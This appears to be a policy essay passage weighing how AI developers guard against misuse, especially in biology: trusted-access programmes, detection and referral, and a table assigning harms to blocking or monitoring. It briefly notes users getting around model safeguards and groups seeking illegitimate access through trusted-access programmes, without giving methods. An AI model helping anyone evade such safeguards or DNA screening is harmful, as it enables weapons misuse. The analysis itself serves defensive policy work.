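Even an honest answer from the user might not show whether the work is dangerous. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A researcher in a similar position today could sincerely tell a reviewer that the work was harmless.

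Better investigation would therefore produce more information, but it might not settle whether the work is harmful. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. Banning everyone involved would mostly have affected people doing ordinary research.

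### Restricting access to trusted users

Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". In these programmes, the developer checks users and their institutions before giving them access, so it relies less on guessing their purpose from what they write. Anthropic already did this on a small scale in 2025, when it exempted some customers from its weapons classifiers after checking their legitimacy and security.

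OpenAI also runs programmes of this kind. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution has to name someone to oversee the access, maintain controls against misuse by its own staff, and report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary. GPT‑Rosalind, a more specialised biology model, has stricter terms. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it for vetted American organisations in April, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September.

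These programmes can also make detection more practical. Suppose a developer moves its riskiest biology abilities from a service with 10 million accounts to a programme with 5,000 vetted researchers. Biologists set off biological alarms much more often than other people, so assume the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them each week. That is 250 alerts, which two people could review, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example. The developer also knows who each user is and can call someone at their institution.

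However, checking who someone is does not reveal what they want. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models respond to biological requests, lists obstacles to tiered access, including shared credentials, faked identities, uneven oversight between institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent. Anthropic has already seen groups try to gain illegitimate access to restricted models through trusted-access programmes and the companies that evaluate models.

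The scientists in Anthropic's cases would be hard to screen as applicants. Several worked on state-supported research, and at least one had the backing of a credible institution. An affiliation check alone might admit them, so the developer would have to decide which countries and institutions to trust. That decision would exclude some honest scientists because of where they work. A small laboratory in a poor country might also struggle to document the controls that a large drug company already has.

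Anthropic's phrase "the only safe way" is therefore too strong if it means that a trusted-access programme is safe by itself. Anthropic would also keep the filters on the most dangerous content and store enough data to identify misuse. The better argument for trusted access is that information about the sender helps more than rereading the message when two people can send the same message for opposite reasons.

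### Whether the authorities could still intervene

A defender of detection can reply that a user with perfect instructions for a weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, carry out difficult work and correct mistakes, which could take weeks or months. If the developer recognises the misuse in that time, it can tell the authorities, who can stop the user.

This is a good objection to treating every dangerous answer as an immediate catastrophe. But it changes what the safety case has to show, because success now depends on a chain of events that the developer only partly controls. The developer has to recognise the misuse, work out who the user really is, and decide to refer the case. An agency must then be able and willing to act in time.

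Suppose the developer recognises half of such cases, identifies the user in 60 per cent of those, and refers half of the users it identifies to the authorities, who stop half of the people referred. The authorities would then stop only 7.5 per cent of the projects. Even if each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, they would stop only 66 per cent. These figures are invented, but a developer that relies on this reply needs evidence of the actual success rate at each step.

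The biological cases show how hard some of these steps are. The resellers' customers hid behind false identities, throwaway email addresses and computers in the United States. Anthropic learned about several of them largely because they revealed their institutions in what they wrote, which a more careful user would not do. Anthropic referred the first case to government authorities. But if a government is paying for the research, its own police have no reason to stop it, and a foreign government may be able to do little beyond diplomacy or sanctions.

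The reply is more convincing for an amateur working alone in a country with capable police. Officers can visit a home, look for equipment and ask the questions Koblentz would ask. But the developer must first refer the case to them, and OpenAI did not do this before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, although it had months to do so.

There is also no record to use in estimating how often the authorities would succeed. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind as a credible concern. Planted attacks can test whether a developer sends a referral, but not whether the police would have found a real laboratory.

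Other people can intervene without knowing that the suspect used AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This screening could stop a project that an AI developer missed. It is less likely to work if a model helps customers evade it, so a developer that relies on screening needs to block requests for such help especially reliably.

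### Dividing the work between prevention and detection

A second reply is that prevention fails too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that users can consistently get around the safeguards on some models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities. A developer that relies on such safeguards to prevent the worst harms may therefore seem no safer than one that relies on detection.

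When harm happens at the moment of output, even a rather poor block prevents more of it than a perfect detector that acts afterwards. Suppose a thousand people a year each try to make one abusive picture. A block that works 99 per cent of the time lets through ten pictures, while a monitor that catches everyone the next day lets through all thousand.

Developers can also find and fix weaknesses in a block before they release the model to the public. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October about weak refusals it had found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, and received updated versions of the model on 6 November, 11 days before the public release.

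A safety case doesn't have to choose one approach for everything. It could assign each harm to the safeguard that has a chance of stopping it:

| Harm | What the safety case mainly relies on | What detection does |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive sexual imagery | Blocking the output | Finds repeat offenders and new jailbreaks |
| Weapons knowledge | Blocking for the public and trusted access for researchers | Finds stolen credentials and misuse by trusted users |
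| Data theft and destructive cyberattacks | Blocking or pausing the riskiest actions | Interrupts later stages and helps warn victims |
| Targeted violence | Detection and referral to the police | Finds the person before the attack |
| Scams and influence campaigns | Detection and bans, with ordinary refusals | Limits how long the operation lasts |
| Copied or released weights | Security against theft, and tests and changes before any open release | Almost nothing once others have a copy |

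For weapons knowledge, the developer should be able to delete every claim about detection from its safety case and still show that the risk is acceptable. If it can't, it needs stricter blocking, fewer users or a less capable model. Hiring more reviewers would not fix the problem. For scams, the developer could reasonably accept weaker blocking if its monitoring has passed realistic tests.

For openly released models, the changes have to withstand people who try to undo them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes careful filtering of the training data as the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It also estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. A company that restricts a dangerous ability may therefore gain only months of protection. That time is useful if others use it to improve DNA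 screening or repair vulnerable software. But once a comparable open model appears, the restriction will protect the public much less, even if the company's own safety case still holds.

The division is also harder to apply than the table suggests, because a developer can't always tell from a request what harm it will cause. A scan of a hospital's network might precede a theft of patient records or an attack that locks every file. A cautious developer could treat each request according to the worst harm it could lead to. But blocking everything that could contribute to an irreversible harm would mean blocking much of what people use AI for, since thieves also use ordinary programming to copy and sort records.

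Developers have to consider how severe a harm is as well as whether it can be reversed. Neither the theft of a customer list nor a pandemic can be undone, but a developer may reasonably accept a small chance of helping with the theft in order to offer a useful programming assistant. The developer should state this openly in the safety case, along with how many such thefts it would tolerate before restricting the model.
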